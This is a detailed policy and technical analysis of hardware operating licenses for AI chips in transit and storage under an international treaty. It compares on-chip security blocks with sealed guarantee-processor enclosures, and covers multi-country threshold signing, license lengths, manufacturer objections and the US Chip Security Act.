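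Finding flaws faster might help attackers and defenders about equally when chips are in regular use, if owners install fixes promptly. For chips in storage, it favors the attacker, who gets better models every few months while the firmware stays the same. If AI doubled the rate at which flaws were found in the example above, the chance of at least one being found would rise from 4% to 8% during a 30-day journey, and from 22% to 39% during six months in storage. Over three years, it would reach 95%.

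Inspectors could regularly open the crates of stored chips, switch on a few chips at a time, install the latest firmware and reseal the crates. Doing this for 10,000 chips every few months would be a lot of work. An attacker who learned of a flaw between visits could still use it until the next visit.

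## Building the check into the chip or a sealed enclosure

Two designs from 2025 move the license check out of the firmware and into hardware. Petrie's embedded off-switch would spread thousands of small locks across the AI chip. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a separate processor beside the chip and seal both in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. Both are meant to withstand someone who can take the chips apart in private, such as the holder of a diverted shipment.

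### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie calls each lock a security block. It is a small circuit that controls a small piece of logic the chip needs, and it has its own random number generator, copy of the issuer's public key and allowance. Each block runs its own nonce exchange. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and without an allowance the block doesn't do its part of the chip's work.

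The part of each block that does useful work can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Other blocks could add numbers. If a block stops, data goes missing or sums come out wrong, and the errors spread through the rest of the computation. An attacker can't simply cut the block out, because that would also remove the switch. Petrie would also place the transistors that check the license next to the ones that do useful work, so that altering one risks damaging the other.

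The manufacturer would fix the public key in the circuit's wiring, where nobody could later replace it. The parts of the chip that collect nonces and deliver licenses would need much less protection, because someone who took them over could discard or delay a license but not forge one.

Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. Petrie argues that a chip with thousands of locks reverses this, since the attacker has to disable every lock. Suppose an attacker can disable a lock without damage 99.9% of the time. On a chip with 10,000 locks, the chance of disabling them all is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. With a method that works 99.99% of the time, the chance rises to 37%.

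Unlocking many chips would also be slow. If each block took one minute of laboratory time (an invented figure), one chip would take about a week. One machine would need more than seven years to unlock 390 chips, the number that could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit in 30 days.

These calculations assume that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If all the blocks had the same design flaw, one discovery could open every block on every chip. They also assume that the attacker has to defeat all the blocks. Petrie writes in one place that this is necessary, and in another that a majority would be enough. The answer probably depends on what the blocks control. If each one controlled only its own part of the chip, an attacker who freed a third of them might be able to run AI work on those parts. Blocks on routes that all data must take would be harder to work around.

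Some attacks use a laser or a sudden change in voltage to make a circuit skip a check. The blocks share a power supply, so one disturbance could reach many of them. Petrie's defense is to have the blocks run their checks at different, random times. Against direct editing of the circuit, he relies partly on the newest chips having features too small for the most common editing tools to resolve. That protection may not last, because tools for imaging and altering chips are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

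The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips with a budget of around $1 billion, or up to about $100,000 per chip. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case.

### How much space the blocks need

Most of each block would be the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The random number generator adds almost nothing, since one published design uses 70 transistors.

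Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Designers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that protecting a circuit against voltage disturbances and against attackers who infer its secrets from its power use takes considerable space. Petrie's main design doesn't need the second protection, because a block that checks signatures with a public key has no secret to leak. Protection against disturbances would still take up space. If it made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5% of the chip's transistors. The designer could keep the share at 0.5% by using 2,000 blocks instead.

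Petrie's paper is inconsistent about the number of blocks per chip. Its estimate of 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip covers only about 600 blocks at 128 bits each, while 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the issuer would have to sign 100 million licenses each time 10,000 chips needed renewal, unless one signature could cover many blocks.

Adding the blocks could also complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop an honest owner's chip from working. Random manufacturing defects should be a minor problem because the blocks make up so little of the chip. A design mistake would be worse because every chip sold would contain it thousands of times.

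### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

Petrie proposes guarding against a shared flaw by putting several kinds of block on the same chip. Each kind would control something essential, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

| Block design | What it would use | What it guards against | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonces and public-key signatures | Theft of secrets from the chip | Good random numbers and a sound signature algorithm |
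| No random numbers | A nonce built from a block ID and a stored counter | A faulty or rigged random number generator | Permanent memory that the chip can reliably write to |
| No public-key cryptography | A secret 256-bit key shared with the issuer | Quantum computers that could forge today's common signatures | Secrecy of the key, on the chip and at the issuer |
| No cryptography | A long list of secret bits shared with the issuer | Any flaw in a cryptographic algorithm or circuit | Secrecy of the list, which shrinks with each license |

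Petrie would give every block a different secret key, shared with the issuer, so that reading one key out of a chip would not unlock the other blocks. The issuer would then have to guard a key for every block, which public-key signatures would make unnecessary. If a million chips each had 10,000 such blocks, there would be 10 billion keys, about 320 gigabytes of data, and anyone who copied them could write licenses for those blocks.

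In the design without cryptography, the manufacturer would write 10,000 secret bits into each block at a trusted facility and give the issuer a copy. To request a license, the block would pick 50 random positions, and the license would have to contain the bits stored there.

Each license reveals up to 50 more bits to anyone who records it. Petrie would therefore renew these blocks monthly and allows for about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and would have to guess the rest. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) combinations at one per second would take a little over a year.

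That estimate is too generous if the block chooses new positions after every wrong answer, because some requests will cover mostly bits the attacker already knows. Each bit in the answer would have an average probability of 0.75 of being right, and all 50 would be right about once in 1.8 million attempts. With a one-second delay for each request and another for each answer, that many attempts would take about six weeks. A one-minute delay would raise this to more than three years and would hardly inconvenience an owner who renews once a month. Restarts are a bigger problem, because each one requires a new license and reveals more of the list.

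### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing the AI chip and its memory with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside would go through this processor. The proposal has wider aims than licensing, such as proving how much computing went into a model without revealing the model. For licensing alone, the processor would only need to block everything when there is no valid license, which would leave the AI chip with nothing to work on.

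Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a processor in this position can treat the AI chip as a black box. The other side of a treaty would then need to examine only the small processor, whose design could be public, and not the manufacturer's trade secrets. They also suggest running the same instructions on several processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results, which would make it harder for any one manufacturer to hide a back door.

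The processor would block the chip unless the owner regularly installed new firmware, for example every three months. Petrie and Aarne would enforce this through the license, which would state the oldest firmware version allowed. After six months in a warehouse, a chip would start up blocked if its clock had kept running. But a three-month license would be far too long to keep chips idle on a 30-day journey. The issuer would need to sign shorter licenses, or the processor would need to clear its allowance at power-off, as the security blocks do.

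Short licenses have to be delivered often. Petrie and Aarne would deliver them through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that owners could receive licenses without worrying that anything would leak out. However, a nonce has to go out before the license can come in, so a data center with only a one-way link would have to rely on stored license IDs or expiry dates instead.

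Petrie and colleagues also consider always allowing some harmless uses, such as running small clusters of chips, so that an issuer could never shut an owner down completely. But the holder of a shipment that is supposed to stay idle could then divide the chips into many small clusters and run them, so the processor would need a stricter setting for chips in transit.

The quickest way to add a guarantee processor to existing hardware might be to replace the network card that connects AI chips to the rest of the data center. But a lock on the card protects only the chips attached to it, so the enclosure would have to prevent someone from removing the chips and leaving the card behind. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest having components check each other's identities and work only with components they recognize.

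### What the enclosure does when someone opens it

One way to detect a break-in is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure's walls. A hole or cut changes the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), and a sensor detects the change. Another way is to send radio waves around the inside and measure how they reflect. Other sensors could detect unusual temperatures, radiation or voltage.

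The usual response to tampering is to erase the chip's secret keys. This protects confidential data and prevents the chip from signing false reports, but it doesn't necessarily stop the chip from computing. Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish between protecting secrets and preventing future use. To prevent use, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before the attacker could disable the check. Capacitors could release a damaging voltage into the chip. The chip could also be built to work only when thousands or millions of antifuses are in a particular pattern, which the tamper response would ruin. A more experimental option is a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

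For chips in use, heat and repairs make such enclosures hard to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that removes this heat has to get through or past the protective wall. Chips also break down. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment, but it is more likely to contain something that needs repair, and opening it gives an attacker access to more chips.

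Neither problem arises in transit, because a chip that is off produces no heat and needs no repairs. A crate with a sensing mesh in its walls, used only for the journey, might be easier to build than a permanent enclosure around working chips. However, the crate would only be a better seal unless it could also disable the chips inside.

### Keeping watch while the power is off

Active sensors need electricity, and shipping a chip means unplugging it. If the sensors lost power along with the chip, a thief could open the enclosure in transit without triggering a response.

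The battery that would keep a chip's clock running could also power the sensors. If the sensors used one milliwatt (an assumed figure), they would need about 4.4 watt-hours for six months, which is less than a phone battery holds, and about 26 watt-hours for three years. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest several layers of batteries. If someone removed a large outer battery, a smaller one inside would trigger the response after a delay long enough for legitimate maintenance.

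Capacitors would trigger the response when the batteries ran low, so a neglected battery would have the same effect as an attack. If the response destroyed the chip, an owner who forgot about a warehouse of 10,000 H100s could lose them all. At a false-alarm rate of one per thousand chips a year, the same warehouse would lose ten chips annually even with charged batteries, and jolts and temperature changes during shipping might make false alarms more common.

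The other way to keep a clock running is to supply power throughout the shipment. This would avoid relying on a small battery for months, but it would conflict with the safeguard of clearing a chip's allowance by cutting its power. The sensors would need a separate power supply, and inspectors would have to confirm that it could not also run the AI chip. The holder could still cut the power to the truck, so the enclosure would need a battery anyway.

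Some enclosures could protect a chip without any power by deriving a key from the enclosure's wall. The electrical properties of the mesh vary slightly from one enclosure to the next, and a physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into a secret number. Each time the chip starts, a circuit would measure the wall, work out the key and use it to decrypt something the chip needs. If someone had drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements would be different and the key would be wrong. After start-up, the same circuit could switch to active monitoring.

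This suits a shipment well. A chip opened on the way would fail to start on arrival, and one that could still answer the inspectors' challenge would give them some evidence that its enclosure was intact. If the key decrypted the firmware, Petrie and Aarne warn, an attacker would need only one decrypted copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, to use on every chip. It would be safer to encrypt settings that differ from chip to chip, such as the calibration values for each chip's connections, provided nobody could easily work them out again. An attacker might also read the key as it passes through the chip's circuits at start-up, so the enclosure must keep anyone from reaching those circuits without breaking the wall.

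### One strong boundary or many weak ones

Ansari compares the two designs. Security blocks have the advantage of being numerous, but they are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them. An enclosure is easier to harden because the designer can concentrate all the defenses on one boundary, but it creates a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has worked out how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its input and output.

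| | Security blocks | Guarantee processor in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker has to defeat | Most or all of thousands of circuits on each chip | One enclosure and one processor, perhaps for several chips |
| Power needed in transit | None | A constant supply for active sensors, or none if the wall provides the key |
| Use with existing chips | Not possible | Possible for some versions |
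| Repair of a flaw found later | Not possible in the fixed circuits | Often possible with new firmware |
| Result of a false alarm | The chip needs a new license | The chip may be destroyed |

Ansari favors the enclosed design for international verification. But the on-chip blocks are clearly better for transit and storage, because they stay locked without a battery for as long as the chip is off.

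Security blocks and a secure enclosure could also work together, and Petrie lists enclosures among the defenses for his blocks. If the chip had security blocks, the enclosure would not have to destroy it when the enclosure's battery failed. The enclosure could instead erase the key that the chip uses to sign reports. Inspectors would then know that something had happened, and the blocks would keep the chip locked while the inspectors investigated.

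It is unclear how well either design would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, but they can't estimate the cost per device. Ansari expects that a state laboratory could alter individual chips, but not thousands of them at a reasonable cost. That limit is less reassuring for long storage than for a short journey, because during long storage even 100 unlocked chips would have time to complete a banned training run.

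Ansari is more worried that a state could sabotage the design or the factory. That would affect every chip at once, and having thousands of blocks doesn't help if they all contain the same hidden weakness. Petrie proposes that auditors examine the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with it. But O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, hidden changes become harder for auditors to find, just as security circuits become harder for attackers to find.

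### Algorithms that nobody can replace

Fixing the license check in the circuit prevents a holder from changing it but also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it. If someone learned to forge signatures under the chosen algorithm, chips already sold would accept the forgeries for as long as they worked. The same would happen if the issuer's private key leaked, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

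ECDSA, the algorithm in his main design, has a known weakness of this kind, because a large enough quantum computer could forge its signatures. Cryptographers have developed replacements but have had less time to look for flaws in them.

HAWK, one of these replacements, was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, a scheme NIST had already selected. HAWK disguised a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, with a transformation. Its security depended on how hard it is to recognize that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

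In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that an attacker can recover a key by solving a series of standard lattice problems in about n/2 dimensions, where n is the size of the scheme. The time needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving that number would cut an attack of 2<sup>128</sup> steps to roughly 2<sup>64</sup>. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

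Human researchers had come close to an attack. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked toward one with a colleague, told the university that they had been missing only one modest step. This should not reassure chip designers much, because AI models can now search for such missing steps in many schemes at once.

HAWK was easy to withdraw because, as Anthropic noted, the attack affected no systems in use. A manufacturer that had built HAWK into a million chips as their only license check could not have withdrawn it. If a third of the blocks on each chip had used HAWK, a third ECDSA and a third secret keys, the ECDSA and secret-key blocks would still have kept the chips locked. This strongly supports Petrie's proposal to mix algorithms and include some blocks with no cryptography. The drawback is that quantum-resistant signatures are generally longer than ECDSA's and may need larger circuits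 than his estimate of 40,000 transistors.

A guarantee processor could switch to a new signature algorithm through a firmware update. But it would also have to check the update's signature, and an attacker who could forge that signature could install firmware with no license check. Requiring two signatures made with different algorithms would reduce this risk.

### Prototypes and tests

Neither design appears to exist yet as a working chip. Petrie's paper bases its estimates on other people's published circuits and reports no simulation or test of a complete security block. In April 2026, Ansari rated both flexHEG and off-switches as "requires R&D".

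Some other parts, besides the flexHEG prototype that measures power use, are also further along than that. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small cryptographic processors in tamper-responsive enclosures, and in April 2025 four of these devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these four, although researchers have broken an older IBM model. The radio-based sensor is less mature, and its published detection tests used only metal probes.

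It is unclear how well these results would apply to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and consists of several pieces of silicon packed closely together. They suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, if chip designers won't cooperate. Engineers could use an FPGA to test how a few security blocks exchange licenses and respond to voltage disturbances. They would learn much less about how hard the blocks are to edit physically, because that depends on the layout of the finished AI chip.

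## Who issues licenses, and what happens when they refuse or fail

Withholding licenses keeps a chip idle only if everyone who could sign one refuses to. Suppose China spends a month moving 10,000 chips between two data centers, and a Chinese agency issues the licenses. The agency announces that it signed none during the move. The United States can't check this, because the chips would accept a license signed in secret. Even an honest agency couldn't prove that it signed nothing. China would have the same problem with American chips licensed by the US Commerce Department.

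If Washington signed the licenses for Chinese chips instead, it would know when it had withheld them. But it could also shut down every Chinese data center by letting the licenses expire. Petrie's 2025 paper mentions both domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible issuers. A domestic regulator is enough to make stolen chips useless, because thieves and smugglers don't control it. A promise between rival states requires both sides to have some control over signing.

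### Sharing the power to sign

Petrie suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign a license. Each chip could store every party's public key and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties could use a threshold signature, in which each party holds a share of a single private key. When enough parties take part, they produce one ordinary signature, and nobody ever holds the whole key. A threshold signature suits a chip with thousands of small locks, because each lock still has only one signature to check.

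The parties can also create new shares when a country joins or leaves, without changing the public key in the chips. The remaining members would then have to erase their old shares, because a country that had left could otherwise combine its old share with theirs.

If k of n parties must sign each license, any k of them can license chips without telling the others, and any n − k + 1 can block every license by refusing. The table applies this to a treaty with nine signing countries, two of which are rivals.

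| Who must sign | Fewest countries that could start chips secretly | Fewest that could block everyone's chips |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 1 | 1 |
| Two-thirds (any six) | 6 | 4 |
| Both rivals and any four others | 6, including both rivals | Either rival alone, or 4 others |
| All nine | No group could do it without the rest | 1 |

If licenses require unanimity, a country that has signed none for a shipment knows that nobody else could have completed one, as long as its own share is safe. It can rely on its own records, whereas with a national issuer it would have to take a rival's word. Under the two-thirds rule, a country has this assurance only if it and the allies it trusts hold at least four of the nine shares. If they hold only three, the other six countries could license chips without their knowledge.

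A two-thirds rule is the same as a unanimity rule when there are two parties, because both must agree. With three parties, the two-thirds rule would let any two secretly license chips against the third.

If licenses require unanimity, any one country can stop every chip in the scheme. One possible compromise, which the published proposals don't seem to include, is to require unanimity only for chips in transit or storage. Before departure, inspectors would load a signed instruction onto each chip to put it into a custody mode, and the chip would record this in permanent memory. It would then accept only a license signed by all nine countries, while running data centers would renew theirs under the two-thirds rule. A hostile country could keep a shipment idle but could not shut down a data center. Each chip would need a second public key and a reliable way to leave custody mode after arrival.

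No signing rule helps if the chips secretly accept an extra key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that don't trust each other could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. For licensing, this would mean that the hardware required both blocs to agree. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

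### Stolen and destroyed keys

Shared signing also makes theft harder. In the nine-country example, an outsider would have to steal six shares under the two-thirds rule and nine under unanimity. A member already holds one share, so it would have to steal five or eight more. In a two-country treaty, either country could cheat after stealing just one share.

Petrie recommends keeping keys in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign messages without revealing the key. But an insider who can send commands to the device can sign licenses without extracting the key. The devices should keep a count of everything they sign, and the parties should compare their counts. A country would know that something was wrong if its device had signed more licenses than the country had approved.

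Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft, but the batches would have to be small. In 30 days, 390 chips could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit, so keeping every batch below that size would require about 2,600 keys for a million chips. Mixing batches within a shipment would also help, because one stolen key would then unlock only a few of the chips on board.

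Petrie warns that destroying the keys would permanently disable the chips, and he recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The two-thirds rule reduces the need for backups because nine countries could lose three shares and still sign. Under unanimity, permanently losing one share would stop every chip once its current license ran out, and a country could cause this deliberately by destroying its own share.

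### How long a license should last

Shorter licenses limit what someone can do with diverted chips, but they also stop honest data centers sooner when the connection to the issuer fails. The table compares one-day and thirty-day licenses for 10,000 chips like the H100. It assumes that owners renew when half the allowance is left and that each renewal restores the full amount.

| | One-day licenses | Thirty-day licenses |
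|---|---|---|
| Most work the chips could do after diversion | 10,000 chip-days | 300,000 chip-days |
| The same work in training runs at the treaty limit | 0.86 | 26 |
| Time before honest owners' chips start to stop in an outage | 12 hours | 15 days |
| Work lost in a three-day outage | About 22,500 chip-days | None |
| Licenses needed each year, at one per chip per renewal | 7.3 million | About 243,000 |

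These diversion figures apply to chips that keep their allowance through a loss of power. If losing power erases the allowance, as in Petrie's 2025 design, license length would matter mostly when a state stopped cooperating without moving the chips. If the state expelled inspectors from a data center with 100,000 chips just after a renewal, one-day licenses would still let the chips do the work of more than eight training runs at the limit, the first in under three hours. Thirty-day licenses would allow more than 250. Short licenses would limit the damage but could not prevent a banned run.

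Petrie suggests planning other ways to carry nonces and licenses during outages, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. A courier might need two days to fly to the issuer and back, which is too slow for a one-day license but fast enough for a week-long one. A week therefore seems a reasonable length if the allowance is erased when the chip powers off, but too long otherwise.

The signing rule also affects how often outages block licensing. Suppose each of the nine countries' signing offices is unavailable 1% of the time, and the failures are unrelated. Under unanimity, at least one office would be down about 8.6% of the time, or 32 days a year. Under the two-thirds rule, signing would fail only when at least four offices were down at once, or less than a minute a year. Real failures would be less independent, since one cyberattack or damaged cable could affect several offices.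 Even so, unanimity and one-day licenses would be fragile together. An attacker could stop a rival's data centers for days by cutting their connection to the issuer.

### An issuer that refuses

A country could also stop signing for political reasons. Because licenses name particular chips, it could refuse only those of a rival. Under unanimity the rival could do the same, and both countries' data centers would shut down within one license period. The threat of retaliation might discourage the first refusal, but it would also give both countries a reason to keep some unlicensed chips in reserve, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

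A treaty could allow refusals only in certain cases, for example for chips on the custody record or chips that had failed an inspection, and could set a deadline for signing licenses. The chips couldn't enforce either rule, though, because they have no way to distinguish a legitimate refusal from a political one.

Aarne and Petrie consider related problems for agreements in which several parties approve updates to the rules that chips enforce. They discuss requiring a supermajority instead of consensus, extending the lifetime of existing rules when the parties disagree, and falling back on a baseline set of rules. Automatically extending operating licenses during a dispute would protect data centers from a veto, but it would also let a state start a dispute to get more computing time. Any extension would have to exclude chips in custody, because otherwise a disagreement could unlock a shipment.

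### Objections from manufacturers and buyers

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely.

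A few days later, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that Nvidia's chips should have none of these because they would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with features that let phone owners locate or erase their phones remotely, because those features are optional and controlled by the user.

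An operating license is a kill switch in the sense that matters to Reber, because someone other than the owner decides whether the chip works, even though it stops by default and not on command. CNAS had argued in its 2024 report that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. That addresses the fear of hidden features, but an attacker could still take over a feature that is publicly known. Shared signing and separate keys for each batch would make a takeover harder. Stopping chips would still be easier than starting them, because an attacker would only need to disrupt the issuer.

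Buyers would also have to believe that the published design was complete. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security modules would be good enough for rival states, partly because manufacturers rush to build them and chip buyers can't easily judge their quality. They prefer open designs that outside experts can review, and point to open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, and seL4, a small operating system core.

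Even an open design could contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival countries design the critical parts together and justify each choice, which would make a weakness harder to hide. They also consider having each bloc build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, so that both have a reason to make them strong. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor because one bloc could use a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips.

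None of this removes the objection to foreign control, because the scheme is meant to give outsiders a say over a country's chips. China might accept that if it had an equal say over American chips. A country with no share of the signing key would get nothing in return, and its companies would have good reason to buy from a supplier whose chips don't need licenses. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, made a similar argument against a much milder bill, warning that rushing to require unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). China opposed the same bill when lawmakers moved to add it and two other export measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

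### How long it would take to build

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. On that estimate, a manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and the beginning of 2031. Ansari's 2026 catalog lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and rates remote disablement as politically speculative. Besides the engineering work, states would therefore have to agree on who held the keys.

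Chips already sold would need a firmware update or would stay outside the scheme. Each manufacturer would have to sign the update for its own chips, so Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei would have to take part as well as Nvidia. For chips that never received the update, the parties would have to rely on seals, inspections and limits on power supply during every journey.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

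The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is the American bill closest to this subject, but it would not require operating licenses. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 and presented it as a measure against smuggling (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the House defense bill on 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

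Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The options include:

- periodic audits at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
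- a location check that times signals between the chip and trusted servers.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that any one of these would be enough under the committee's version. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could give a company time to move evidence before the auditors arrive.

These checks would reveal little about how chips were used in transit. Auditors would visit only the destination, and an unplugged chip can't respond to a location signal. A shipment that arrived two weeks late with every chip present could still pass all three checks.

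The amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) An operating license is such a mechanism, though the wording doesn't forbid Commerce to consider one. Another clause comes closer to licensing. It would require Commerce to study possible improvements within two years, including methods for "the prevention of unauthorized use". Commerce could then require improved mechanisms up to two years later, which Rehman notes could mean waiting about four years after the Act becomes law.

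Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would start the custody record a license issuer would need. Rehman argues that this should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. But the rules would not apply to chips in the United States, so they would give China no assurance about those chips.

Administering the Chip Security Act would be a small burden compared with issuing licenses. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Manufacturers may also find the bill's tracking measures less difficult than their trade group suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia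 staff telling him that "of course" the company could do the tracking. He was not describing a license check.

It is not certain that the final defense bill will include the Act, which was one of three chip bills that lawmakers wanted to attach. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills, and Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

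House Republicans then published the text of the defense bill, dated 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reports that the bill would require Commerce to refuse export licenses for the most advanced chips to companies based in China and several other countries, and would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the number going to users in the United States. The article does not mention the Chip Security Act, so it doesn't show whether the Act's location and diversion checks remained in the bill. The bill had not become law as of 9 December.
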